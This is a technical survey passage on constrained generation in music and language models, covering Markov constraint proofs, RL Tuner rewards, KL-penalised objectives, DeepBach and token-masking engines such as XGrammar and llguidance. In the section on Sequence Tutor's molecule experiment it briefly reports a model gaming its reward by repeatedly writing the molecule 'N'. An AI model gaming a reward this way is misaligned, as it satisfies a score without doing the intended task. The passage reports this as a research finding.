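In 2016 Rivaud, Pachet and Roy proved in *Sampling Markov Models under Binary Equality Constraints Is Hard* that, unless P = NP, no efficient general method exists for arbitrary sets of equalities. Map colouring shows how the proof works. Suppose the symbols are colours and the chain allows any two neighbouring symbols that differ. A long enough sequence can follow a route that crosses every border on a map, and equality rules can force each country to have the same colour on every visit. A valid sequence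 then exists only if the map has a valid colouring, which is hard to determine even with only three colours. Rivaud and colleagues showed that even deciding whether a valid sequence exists is NP-complete. Counting the valid sequences is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Exact sampling by sums of this kind therefore faces the same difficulty.

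They also tried removing dead ends after each draw and ignoring future validity. Using a chain learned from 232 Beatles songs, they asked for eleven chords, with the first, fourth, eighth and ninth equal and the sixth equal to the seventh. The program found valid sequences quickly, but their frequencies differed greatly from the chain's probabilities. Its most frequent output was a long run of G5 chords ending with a plain G.

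Some patterns of equalities are easier to handle. If the equalities do not cross, the program can merge the equal positions and sum out the free ones between them, which leaves an ordinary chain. If a block of chords returns later in the same order, merging produces a ring. Fixing one chord cuts the ring open, and the program runs the backward pass once for each chord that could stand there. This multiplies the amount of computation by the number of chords, but the amount does not depend on the length of the repeated block. Rivaud and colleagues used this method to generate twelve-chord sequences in the style of Charlie Parker whose last four chords repeat the first four, with the correct probabilities.

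### Models that look back a variable distance

The Continuator used a variable-order Markov model. It looked for the longest recent passage that also occurred in its training material and continued from there. Short contexts lose the style and long ones lead to copying, so such a model uses a long context where it has one and a shorter one where it does not. A later version of the Continuator accepted rules about particular positions, but it only removed notes that had no possible continuation. *Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (Pachet, 2026) gave an exact method.

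His small example shows why the older approach fails. The training data consist of ten copies of the sequence 0 1 2 4, ten of 0 1 3 5, one of 0 1 3 4, and a thousand each of 6 2 5 and 6 3 4. The model uses up to two previous symbols. It has generated 0 1 and must generate two more symbols, the second of which must be 4. After 0 1, the data contain 2 ten times and 3 eleven times, so the model gives them probabilities of 10/21 and 11/21. Both can be followed by 4, so a filter that checks only whether a valid ending is possible keeps both and leaves their probabilities unchanged.

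But in the data, the sequence 1 2 always leads to 4, while 1 3 leads to 4 only once in eleven times. Multiplying each symbol's probability by its future validity gives 10/21 · 1 = 10/21 for the symbol 2 and 11/21 · 1/11 = 1/21 for the symbol 3. Dividing by their sum, Z = 11/21, gives exact probabilities of 10/11 and 1/11. The filter chooses 3 more than half the time, when it should choose it about 9% of the time.

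Pachet also considers a compromise that keeps the variable-order model for choosing symbols but uses an order-one chain to estimate the chance of a valid continuation. That chain does not distinguish 1 2 from 6 2. Since the thousand copies of 6 2 5 dominate its counts, it treats 2 as very unlikely to lead to 4, and it errs in the opposite direction for 3.

| Method | Symbol 2 first | Symbol 3 first | KL divergence from the exact conditional distribution |
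|---|---|---|---|
| Check only that a valid ending is possible | 47.6% | 52.4% | 0.88 bits |
| Take future validity from an order-one chain | 0.9% | 99.1% | 3.4 bits |
| Take future validity from the same variable-order model | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0 bits |

A wrong estimate of the future can therefore do more damage than no estimate. Pachet solves this by running the backward pass over the contexts that the model really uses, each paired with a state of the rule's automaton. These contexts are the combinations of K previous notes that occur in the training material, along with the shorter contexts the model may fall back on. Pachet leaves out the other combinations because there would soon be too many to handle. On two tiny examples, the resulting Z agreed with a full enumeration of the valid sequences.

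For a larger test, he used the 592 notes of Bach's Prelude in C. The program had to write 32 notes, end on C, and never reproduce five consecutive notes of the Prelude. Contexts of up to six notes on 25 pitches give about 244 million combinations, but the program needed only 1,205 pairs of context and automaton state. The backward pass took less than a tenth of a second, and each melody took less than half a millisecond.

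The same test showed a limit to exact conditioning. With contexts of one note, a melody from the unfiltered model had a 0.7% chance of passing both rules. With contexts of up to two notes, the chance was about three in a billion, and with three or more it was zero. A model that always follows the longest matching context in a single short piece inevitably reproduces passages from it. When Z is zero, there is no conditional distribution for any algorithm to sample from.

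Pachet therefore let the program fall back further. At each note it used the longest context from which a valid ending was still possible, and weighted the choices by future validity calculated for that context length. Every melody passed, and about 97% of the notes came from contexts of two notes, even when the program could have used six. Pachet notes that this procedure does not sample exactly from any one model fixed in advance. Copied passages averaged four notes, the most the rule allowed. He did not measure how varied or musical the melodies were, or run the approximate methods on the same task.

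Every method in this line depends on a manageable set of contexts to sum over. Neural models generally lack one because their next prediction can depend on everything written so far, as Pachet and Roy (2026) point out in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*. Where such a set exists, the backward pass can handle preferences as well as rules. *Attractive and Repulsive Pattern Control in Sequence Generation* (Pachet, 2026) gives each pattern a weight that makes it rarer or more common, and a weight of zero bans it. Pachet used these weights to discourage a variable-order model from repeating its own recent patterns. In 4,096-note continuations of two Bach pieces, the share of eight-note patterns that had already occurred fell from 14.0% to 6.4%. The share of two- and three-note patterns that also occurred in the source fell from 95.6% to 93.7%, so the continuations lost a little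 of the original style as they became more varied.

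## Turning composition rules into rewards, 2016 to 2020

The backward pass does not work for a recurrent neural network, which reads one note at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on every note so far. With 38 possible events at each step, there are about 6 × 10¹⁵ different histories after only ten steps, and the pass would have to compute a separate future validity for each. Briot, Hadjeres and Pachet (2017), in *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation*, list the difficulty of adding controls as a drawback of deep networks. A programmer can attach controls to a Markov model because it is an automaton, but a network spreads what it has learned over many units, with no obvious place to attach them. However, networks capture longer patterns and generalise better.

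Many researchers therefore gave up exactness. Some turned the rules into rewards or costs, and others trained networks that take the constraint as an input. Their networks were small, often with only a few hundred units per layer, so the results are a poor guide to current reward training on musical rules.

### Rewards for following music theory

Natasha Jaques developed RL Tuner, the best known of these systems, in 2016 as an intern at Magenta, Google's research project on machine-made music and art. *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) described the method, and a revised paper in 2017 renamed it Sequence Tutor.

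The base model was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates control what information it retains, with a single layer of 100 cells. The team trained it to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. It predicted notes in held-out melodies with 92% accuracy, but the melodies it generated lacked direction and were repetitive. Nearly two thirds of their notes belonged to a stretch in which the same note recurred too often.

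The team wrote a set of rules, drawing on Robert Gauldin's textbook of eighteenth-century counterpoint. Magenta's *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), a blog post by Jaques, explains them in plain words. A melody earned reward if it did the following:

- stayed in one key
- began on the tonic and returned to it at the start of the last bar
- repeated a note no more than four times in a row, unless a rest or a held note intervened
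- moved mostly by small steps, with some larger harmonious intervals and no jumps of more than an octave
- followed a large leap with movement in the opposite direction
- reached its highest and lowest notes only once each
- avoided closely resembling itself one, two or three beats earlier
- contained motifs, defined as bars with at least three different notes, and repeated them

The rewards varied greatly in size. The penalty for each excessively repeated note was 100 points, while the reward for a unique highest or lowest note, given at the end of the melody, was only 3.

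Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to increase the reward that its choices bring. Here each choice was the next note a, given the melody so far, s, and the reward was

log p(a | s) + r(a, s) / c,

where r is the music-theory score and c controls its weight. A frozen copy of the original network supplied p. Without this term, the model could have learned one simple melody that collected the points. The team set c to 0.5 because they liked those melodies best.

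They compared three ways of learning from this reward. Q-learning estimates the total future reward that would follow each possible note, and the resulting policy always picks the note with the highest estimate. The method does not reward variety, so the policy would always write the same continuation from the same starting point.

Ψ-learning and G-learning penalise the KL divergence of the new model π from the old model p. The penalty is the average of log π − log p, so it rewards π both for choosing notes that are likely under p and for choosing unpredictably. Ψ-learning estimates a value Ψ for each note and draws notes with probability proportional to exp(Ψ). G-learning leaves log p out of the estimate and draws notes with probability proportional to p · exp(G). Since Ψ = log p + G, both methods have the same optimum, and any difference between their results comes from imperfect training.

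All three versions halved the weight of a reward for each step of delay, so a reward ten notes away counted about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. The backward pass, by contrast, gives a required last note its full weight from the first note onward.

### Rule-following before and after training

Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies from each model and measured how well they followed the rules.

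| | Original network | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Melodies with a unique lowest note | 49.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
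| Notes in motifs | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in repeated motifs | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Self-correlation at 1, 2 and 3 beats | −0.16, 0.14, −0.13 | −0.11, 0.03, 0.03 | −0.10, −0.01, 0.01 | 0.55, 0.31, 0.17 |

Training almost eliminated the excessive repetition, which carried the heaviest penalty, and made motifs common. But all three models left the key more often than the original network did, and fewer of their melodies had a unique highest note. The team attributed the drop in unique highest notes to the small reward for them.

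Even the best model started on the tonic less than 29% of the time. A filter could have satisfied that rule every time by fixing the first note and letting the original network continue, which would have sampled exactly from the network's distribution conditioned on the rule. A mask could have prevented a fifth repetition, much as Hiller and Isaacson had limited repeats in the 1950s. The experiments did not include a filter, so they do not show whether training produced better melodies than blocking the same faults would have.

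To check whether the models still resembled the original network, the team trained another version on the music rules alone, without log p in the reward. The original network gave this version's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, equivalent to a probability of 0.026 per note, which is about what choosing at random among the 38 possible events would give. The three full models all scored higher, and G-learning scored highest, though it followed the rules somewhat less well. A high average probability is not evidence of diversity, because a model that wrote the same typical melody every time would also score well.

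In the listening test, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers heard pairs of randomly selected melodies and rated which they preferred. They gave 192 ratings, and each model appeared in about half of the comparisons. The differences between models were highly significant (Kruskal–Wallis χ²(3) = 109.48, p < 0.001). Listeners preferred all three trained models to the original network, and preferred Q and Ψ to G, with no significant difference between Q and Ψ. The original network was a weak baseline because its melodies were full of rests and repeated notes.

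The 2017 paper also applied the method to molecules written as strings of characters. Validity is a hard rule here, because many strings do not describe a possible molecule. Training raised the share of valid strings only from 30.3% to 35.8%. Rejection sampling would need 3.3 draws per valid molecule from the original model and 2.8 from the trained one. The reward also covered properties useful in drugs, and the model learned to exploit it, for example by writing the one-letter molecule "N" over and over. Even after the team added penalties to stop this, the trained model tended to produce simpler molecules with more carbon, and their average score for resemblance to known drugs fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

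*Bach2Bach* (2018) reused the design, combining a similar reward with rules from several theory books. *Melodic Line Generation with RNNs, RL and CP* (2022) used RL Tuner to combine a trained network with constraint programming, on the grounds that machine learning alone cannot enforce constraints.

### The target of a penalised reward

The KL-penalised objective later became a standard way to fine-tune language models on human preferences. It has an exact optimum, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use to explain why the penalty preserves diversity. Let r(x) be the reward for a complete output and b the strength of the penalty, which corresponds to c in Sequence Tutor. Training looks for the distribution q that maximises

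J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − b · KL(q‖p).

Now define a reweighted version of the base model,

p_b(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/b) / N_b,

where N_b is the sum of p(x) · exp(r(x)/b) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = log p_b(x) − r(x)/b + log N_b. Substituting this into the KL term cancels the reward and leaves

J(q) = b · log N_b − b · KL(q‖p_b).

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p_b and negative otherwise. The optimum is therefore p_b, the base model with each probability multiplied by exp(r(x)/b) and rescaled.

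Suppose the reward is 1 for an output that passes a rule and 0 for one that fails. Then N_b = Z · exp(1/b) + 1 − Z, where Z is the acceptance rate, and the optimum still breaks the rule with probability

(1 − Z) / (Z · exp(1/b) + 1 − Z),

a formula that *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) also derives. All valid outputs receive the same multiplier, so they keep their relative probabilities at every value of b. As b approaches zero, the probability of breaking the rule vanishes and each valid output approaches p(x)/Z. That is the exact conditional distribution g. An ideal filter and an ideal penalised reward thus aim at the same target.

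The two-note melodies that must end on C, with Z = 0.40, show how this happens.

| | Base model | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.2 | Limit as b → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 10% | 16.1% | 20.8% | 24.7% | 25% |
| GC | 30% | 48.3% | 62.3% | 74.2% | 75% |
| CG | 40% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GG | 20% | 11.9% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 0% |

A rule that the base model satisfies less often needs a smaller b, but not a much smaller one. For 99% of outputs to pass, b must be about 0.2 here and about 0.09 for the rule that a text contain "amazing", which only 0.23% of the base model's samples satisfied.

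The formula also gives a rough idea of how far Sequence Tutor was from its ideal. With c = 0.5 and no discounting of later rewards, a penalty of 100 would divide a melody's probability by e²⁰⁰, or nearly 10⁸⁷, effectively banning it. A reward of 3 would multiply the probability by e⁶, or about 400. If nothing else changed, that reward would raise the share of melodies with a unique highest note from 65% to 99.9%, but the share fell. Discounting, competing rules and imperfect training could all have contributed to the gap.

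Setting b to zero gives a different result from letting it approach zero. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that without the penalty, every distribution over valid outputs earns the maximum reward of 1. A model that always writes GC scores as well as g, so the objective does not reward variety. Any positive b, however small, breaks the tie in favour of g.

In practice, a very small b is risky too, because a network usually cannot represent the optimum exactly and training can only reach an approximation. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One model breaks the rule 7% of the time but keeps the valid outputs in the right proportions. Another breaks it only 2% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output that should have 36%. The second model scores better on the objective once b falls below about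 0.06, because its gain of five percentage points in validity then outweighs its greater distance from the base model. Lowering b to enforce validity more strongly can therefore move training away from g.

Rejection sampling avoids this compromise. Korbak and colleagues describe filtering and fine-tuning as two ways to approximate a chosen target, and recommend choosing the target separately from the method.

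### Reshaping a whole piece

A program can also leave the network unchanged and apply the costs to the music while sampling. *Imposing Higher-Level Structure in Polyphonic Music Generation using Convolutional Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Lattner, Grachten and Widmer, 2016) does this with a network that models all the notes of a piece at once. The program starts from random noise on a grid of 512 time steps and 64 pitches, then alternates between Gibbs sampling and gradient descent. Gibbs sampling repeatedly redraws some variables given the current values of the others, which makes the texture more like the training music. Gradient descent nudges each note's value, a number between 0 and 1, to reduce the rule costs.

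The costs measured how far the new piece differed from a template piece in three respects: which passages resembled each other, how the key changed, and where notes began within the bar. In each of 250 rounds, the program took 20 gradient steps and then 1,500 Gibbs steps, with an extra gradient step after every 100 Gibbs steps. It kept the version that best combined low cost with high plausibility under the network.

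Repeated passages are hard to enforce even with Markov chains, as Rivaud and colleagues had proved. Lattner and colleagues avoided that difficulty by accepting approximate repetition, but acknowledged that Markov constraints were more exact. The changes that imposed the template's structure and those made by Gibbs sampling worked against each other, so the structure partly faded during each Gibbs phase. Of 20 pieces, they presented the four with the best combined scores. The rejected pieces had missing repetitions, wrong keys or empty stretches. Looser constraints generally improved musical quality.

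The team measured structure by information rate, which is low for both random and very repetitive music and high when repetition and variation are in balance. Across 102 pieces, the constrained samples scored higher than samples from the same network without constraints and from two recurrent models, but lower than Mozart's sonatas. The team trained the network on only three Mozart movements because it could not model all 34 available pieces well, and accepted that its output would resemble fragments of those three. Because the method selected the best compromise, the pieces were not samples from g or any other specified distribution.

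*DeepBach* (Hadjeres, Pachet and Nielsen, 2016) used resampling to impose hard constraints on individual notes. It writes four-part chorales in the style of Bach with one predictor for each voice. Each predictor estimates a note from the notes before it, after it and sounding with it. The program fills the score with random notes, then repeatedly picks a voice and a moment and redraws that note. To keep a given soprano melody, it never redraws that voice. A user can also mask any position to allow only certain notes there. Unlike the Illiac, the program returns to earlier notes many times, so it can change them to fit a constraint later in the score.

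Hadjeres and colleagues found that the four predictors were not consistent with any single joint distribution. If they had been, the procedure would in the long run have sampled exactly from that distribution, conditioned on the constraints, provided it could reach every permitted piece. The procedure still settles into a stable distribution, but there is no explicit base model p from which to calculate g.

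DeepBach was trained on four fifths of a set of 2,503 chorales, made by transposing 352 of Bach's. It then wrote new harmonies for the hymn tunes of 50 of the remaining chorales. In an online test, 1,272 people heard 12-second extracts and guessed whether Bach or a computer had written them. Listeners attributed DeepBach's extracts to Bach about half the time, though those with more musical training were better at telling the two apart. Some of DeepBach's chorales contained parallel octaves, a classic fault in which two voices move together an octave apart. A list of allowed notes for each position cannot rule this out, because the fault depends on how two voices move.

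### Giving the network the constraint

Hadjeres and Nielsen (2017), in *Interactive Music Generation with Positional Constraints using Anticipation-RNNs*, wanted the speed of writing from left to right and explicitly aimed at g. Anticipation-RNN has two recurrent networks. One reads the user's fixed notes from the end of the piece to the beginning and produces a summary, at each position, of the constraints still to come. The other writes the melody forwards, using the summary and the notes so far. The backward network serves a similar purpose to the backward pass for Markov chains, but it learns its summaries from data instead of calculating future validity. They trained the system on the soprano melodies of Bach's chorales, revealing arbitrary subsets of the notes as constraints.

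Generation needs only two network calls per note. In the examples, the melody begins to rise or fall before it reaches a distant fixed note. Hadjeres and Nielsen generated 10,000 six-bar melodies under one set of constraints, and every melody satisfied them. They also plotted each melody's probability with the constraints against its probability from the same network without them. On logarithmic scales, exact conditioning would put every point on a line parallel to the diagonal. The best-fit line was nearly parallel, so the probabilities were roughly proportional on average, although individual melodies could still be too common or too rare. The system handled only fixed notes, and Hadjeres and Nielsen left rules about rhythm or equality between notes to future work.

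## Token masks in language and music models, 2021 to 2026

A per-step filter needs only a model's probabilities for the next token, so it works with neural networks that have too many possible histories for a backward pass. In 2021 Torsten Scholak, Nathan Schucher and Dzmitry Bahdanau built one called PICARD for language models that translate English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022), which used PICARD as its baseline, describes how it works. A parser reads the unfinished query with each candidate token added, and rejects the token if the result breaks SQL syntax or names a table that the database does not have. To save time, PICARD tests only the few tokens that the model ranks highest. According to *Semantic Parsing for Complex Data Retrieval* (2023), PICARD almost eliminated invalid queries, and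 four of the top ten entries on a public ranking of such systems used it.

PICARD used beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial outputs in parallel. Like CHORAL in the 1980s, it searched for one good answer. In later filtering for general-purpose models, which programmers call constrained decoding, the filter usually covers the whole vocabulary and the model samples normally from the allowed tokens.

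### One masked step

A language model first gives every token a score, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

The filter acts between these two operations. A parser or automaton that has read the text so far lists the tokens that may come next. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines the mask as a vector with 0 for each of these tokens and −∞ for all others. The program adds this mask to the scores before softmax. Since exp(−∞) is 0, forbidden tokens get a probability of zero, and softmax scales the probabilities of the allowed tokens to sum to 1. The program then draws a token, the parser or automaton reads it, and the cycle repeats until the program draws the end marker, which the mask allows only once the text is complete.

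Suppose a shop's software asks a model whether an item is in stock, and the reply must be either `{"stock":true}` or `{"stock":false}`. Without a mask, the model might begin with "Yes". The mask blocks that and allows only tokens that start the required text. Now suppose the model is choosing among four tokens after the output reaches `{"stock":`.

| Next token | Score | Probability | Masked score | Masked probability |
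|---|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 | 83% |
| `"` (to begin a word such as "yes") | 1.5 | 30% | −∞ | 0% |
| `false` | 0.4 | 10% | 0.4 | 17% |
| `null` | 0.4 | 10% | −∞ | 0% |

The model gives the allowed tokens a total probability of 0.6, and `true` remains about five times as likely as `false`. If the program draws `true`, the mask then allows only the closing brace, followed by the end marker.

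Moskal, Nori and colleagues give code in *LLGuidance* for both masking and redrawing a token that fails. The two methods give the same probabilities, as they did for notes. Redrawing can take as many tries as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and the model cannot start on the next token until one has passed. A mask depends only on the text so far, so the CPU can prepare it while the GPU calculates the scores. If the mask is ready before the scores, filtering adds almost no time.

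### Finding the allowed tokens quickly

Testing the whole vocabulary at every step is slow. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) reports that doing so with a simple JSON parser took 66 milliseconds per mask, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed only about 6 milliseconds to produce a token.

In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) moved most of the token checking to before generation. Their method, released in the Outlines library, starts from a regular expression, a pattern such as "four digits" that a finite automaton can check. For each token in the vocabulary, the program finds every state from which the automaton can read the whole token, and adds the token to that state's list. During generation it only looks up the current state's list, and the average lookup time does not grow with the vocabulary.

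Their example is a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, every token except `A` is allowed. If the model draws `.2`, the automaton moves to a state where only `42` and `1` are allowed, because a number cannot have a second decimal point. If it draws `1` instead, the same four tokens are still allowed. The program must build and store a list of allowed tokens for every state, which takes time and memory when the pattern is complicated.

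JSON also allows lists inside lists to any depth, and a finite automaton cannot track an unlimited number of open brackets. Programmers describe such nesting with a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves. A pushdown automaton checks it by adding a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. The stack has no maximum size, so nobody can list the allowed tokens in advance for every possible stack. But *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) points out that many continuations are always valid or always invalid, whatever the stack contains.

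XGrammar, the engine that Dong and colleagues built, determines in advance whether a token is valid when the answer doesn't depend on the full stack, and checks the stack only for the other tokens. Inside a string, for example, an ordinary word is valid wherever the string occurs, but the token `"]` closes the string and then a list, so it is valid only if the string is in a list. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a grammar for JSON, only 1,134 tokens required the full stack. Checking in advance what could follow each grammar rule reduced that number to 120. With all the improvements, the time per mask fell from 66 milliseconds to 0.018.

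The engine llguidance, which Moskal and colleagues developed at Microsoft, prepares very little in advance. Like a compiler, it divides the work between a fast automaton, which groups characters into units such as numbers and strings, and a slower parser, which checks the order of the units. The parser is used for only 0.1% to 1% of tokens. The engine also arranges the vocabulary as a tree, in which tokens with the same opening characters share a branch. If a rule allows only digits, rejecting `1e` also rules out `1e1` and `1e2` without further tests. In a benchmark of JSON schemas, which specify the fields and types of data that an object must have, computing a mask took about 50 microseconds on average. OpenAI began offering output constrained by a schema in August 2024 and was using llguidance for it by May 2025.

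Every engine has to handle tokens whose boundaries differ from those of the grammar's symbols. A token can span several symbols. In a JSON example from Moskal and colleagues, the Llama token `":"` closes a field name, adds the colon and opens the next string. A token can also leave it unclear whether a symbol is finished. In Willard and Louf's example, a Python program begins with `def f`. The `f` could be the whole function name or the start of `foo`, so the filter must allow tokens that fit either reading. Dong and colleagues note that Outlines could misjudge tokens that covered several symbols, because it considered only the latest symbol. XGrammar reads single bytes, so a token can start or stop anywhere, even partway through a character.

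### Speed and schema coverage

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared engines on about 10,000 schemas from real software. For schemas that describe function calls, an 8-billion-parameter Llama took a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without a mask. It took about 30 with Outlines or the grammar engine of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, and 6.4 with Guidance, the library from which llguidance developed. Guidance was faster than the model alone because it can skip generation steps when the schema leaves no choice, such as for the name of a required field. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema. Three members of the JSONSchemaBench team also wrote llguidance.

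In other measurements, the overhead was below 10%. In Dong and colleagues' test, XGrammar increased the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds. Dang, Song and colleagues measured an 8% slowdown from masking on a set of function-calling tasks (*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*).

AI agents make masks harder to prepare, because each request may offer a different set of tools with different schemas. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the text free until the model writes a tag that names a tool, then applies that tool's schema. It also reuses masks for parts that different schemas share. When each of 100 requests offered 500 tools chosen at random from a pool of 1,908, no request could reuse another's complete grammar, but about 96% of the parts were reusable. In tests on realistic tool calls, preparation took about 10 milliseconds,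 compared with over a second for the original XGrammar. Generation was at most 6% slower than without masks.

The developers disagree about which engine is fastest. Li and colleagues measured llguidance at 250 to more than 1,000 microseconds per token on tool calls, while Moskal and colleagues report 50 microseconds for JSON schemas. Moskal and colleagues also found that the original XGrammar often needed seconds, and sometimes minutes, to prepare a schema. Each team chose its own test workload, so these figures do not establish a general ranking.

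Engines also differ in how much of the JSON Schema standard they support. Geng and colleagues generated one output per schema with a 1-billion-parameter Llama and counted how many outputs were valid. If an engine rejected a schema or took too long, that counted as a failure.

| | Function calls | Medium schemas from GitHub | Hard schemas from GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 90% | 38% | 13% |
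| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI's service, with its own model | 89% | 12% | 9% |

OpenAI's service accepted few of the harder schemas, but in each of these three sets it produced valid output for at least 92% of the schemas it accepted. XGrammar accepted many more but enforced some of them only in part. In the standard's official test suite, it let invalid data through in 38 of 45 categories, compared with one for Guidance. But Guidance had compilation errors in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. An engine that enforces only part of a schema cannot guarantee valid output, so the application must still check it. These figures date from January 2025, before OpenAI switched to llguidance, which supports more of the standard.

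### Masks in symbolic music

Music models can use masks in the same way if they represent notes as tokens in a fixed order. *MIDI-GPT* (Pasquier, Ens and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of about 20 million parameters for pieces with several instruments, which uses separate tokens for a note's pitch, starting time and duration. The program masks the token that ends a bar until the current note is complete, because a note whose pitch was followed directly by that token would have no duration. These masks only ensure that the program can turn the tokens back into music, whereas the Illiac's rules concerned which notes sounded acceptable together.

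MIDI-GPT users can also choose an instrument, and the system guarantees that choice. Other settings, such as note density, are less strict. The program inserts a token for the desired density before the music, and the model has learned from its training data what usually follows that token, but it can still generate too many notes.

*SymPAC* (Chen, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combines two kinds of rule in one finite automaton. Some rules come from the notation, such as requiring a genre token after the token that starts a bar. Others come from the user. If the user asks for rock, the automaton allows only the rock token in that position. Each piece begins with a plan that gives the genre, section, tempo, chords and instruments of every bar. The user can specify part of the plan and let the model write the rest before it generates the notes.

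The mask fixes the chord label in the plan but doesn't guarantee that the notes fit the chord. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the model with 20 popular chord progressions and used a chord detector to check whether the music followed them. A stricter mask could allow only notes that belong to the current chord, but it would remove the passing notes that most melodies contain.

### Rules about meaning

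A grammar cannot express every useful rule about a program. In a language that forbids adding text to a number, `1 + myString` is an error, but it becomes valid if the next token is `.length`, which gives the number of characters in the text. A filter that rejected the unfinished expression would be too strict. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether at least one completion of the code would satisfy the rule.

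In ChopChop's introductory example, the model must write a sum of odd integers with an even total. After `1+2`, ChopChop forbids another plus sign, because that would make the even number 2 a finished term. But it allows another 2, because `1+22` can still become `1+221`. To check a token, it builds a finite description of all the programs that begin with the text so far and that token. Functions written by the user remove the programs that break the rule, and the token is allowed if any program remains. No algorithm can determine exactly whether any remain for every rule, so the functions may have to approximate.

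Nagy and colleagues used the method to enforce correct types in part of TypeScript, and to make a model write programs equivalent to a given one. The models satisfied these rules more often than with no mask or with a mask for grammar alone. However, the test checks only whether a valid completion exists, not how probable it is. Pachet's variable-order example showed how far the resulting distribution can be from the exact conditional distribution.

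*SEM-CTRL*, by Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, expresses rules as a grammar with added logical conditions, which can use facts about the task. It combines these rules with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and concentrates on the most promising. On tasks that included planning and combinatorial puzzles, small models using this method outperformed larger ones, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Part of the gain may come from the search, which gives the small model many chances to find a good answer. Because the search favors good answers, the outputs are not samples from g either.

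### Checking the whole output and retrying

Many applications use no mask and instead generate a complete output, run a validator on it, and call the model again if the output fails. This works with an online service that returns only text, and with tests that need the finished output, such as running a program. If every attempt starts from the same prompt, the method is rejection sampling and is exact. It depends on random sampling, since a model set to always choose its most probable token would normally repeat the same mistake.

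Applications usually limit the number of attempts to some K, so a request with acceptance rate Z gets no valid output with probability (1 − Z)ᴷ. The limit does not change the relative probabilities of the valid outputs for a given request, but it does change the mix of requests that succeed. Suppose half of the requests have an acceptance rate of 90% and half a rate of 10%. With three attempts, 99.9% of the first group succeed and 27.1% of the second, so the harder requests make up only 21% of the accepted outputs. Training data built from those outputs would contain too few hard examples.

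Some applications add the failed output and the validator's error message to the prompt for the next attempt. This can reduce the number of attempts, but it changes the distribution the model samples from. Suppose that, for the two-note melodies that must end on C, the model always responds to the message "the last note must be C" by changing only that note. Half of its melodies open on C, so CC and GC become equally common, as they do when a program redraws only the last note. A real model might rewrite more of the output, and the result would depend on how it responds to the message.

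A program can also use a mask for local rules and check the rest at the end. Xu, Li and Hou (2026), in *From Image to Music Language*, did this to create training data for a system that reads sheet music. They generated bars of music in a compact notation, using a mask to enforce a table of which kinds of token could follow each other. They then dropped any score with faults such as an incomplete rhythmic group, an engraving failure or notes whose order in time clearly contradicted their order on the page. The remaining samples may under-represent unusual notation that the engraving software handles badly.

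### Valid form, wrong content

A mask guarantees only that the output follows its rule. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, what year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born, and required four digits beginning with 19. It answered 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

Li and colleagues used a benchmark of tool calls to compare how many calls matched the schema with how many were correct.

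| Llama model | Valid, no mask | Correct, no mask | Valid, with mask | Correct, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 22% | 6% | 100% | 33% |
| 3 billion | 41% | 33% | 100% | 78% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 59% | 100% | 81% |
| 70 billion | 52% | 46% | 100% | 86% |

The improvement is large because a malformed call always fails. For the largest model, about 88% of valid calls were correct without a mask and 86% with one. The mask therefore seems to have helped mainly by making more calls valid, not by improving the choice of tool or the values supplied. Researchers disagree about whether masks make answers worse on other tasks.

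A mask can also force an answer from a model that would otherwise decline to give one. If the allowed tokens have a combined probability of only 0.1%, the program still rescales them to 100% and draws one. The application receives a normal-looking reply, with no sign of the problem unless it records that combined probability, the feasible mass. To avoid this, the rule can allow refusals. In an example from Moskal and colleagues, the model first reasons about the request in free text, then produces either an address in JSON or a refusal.

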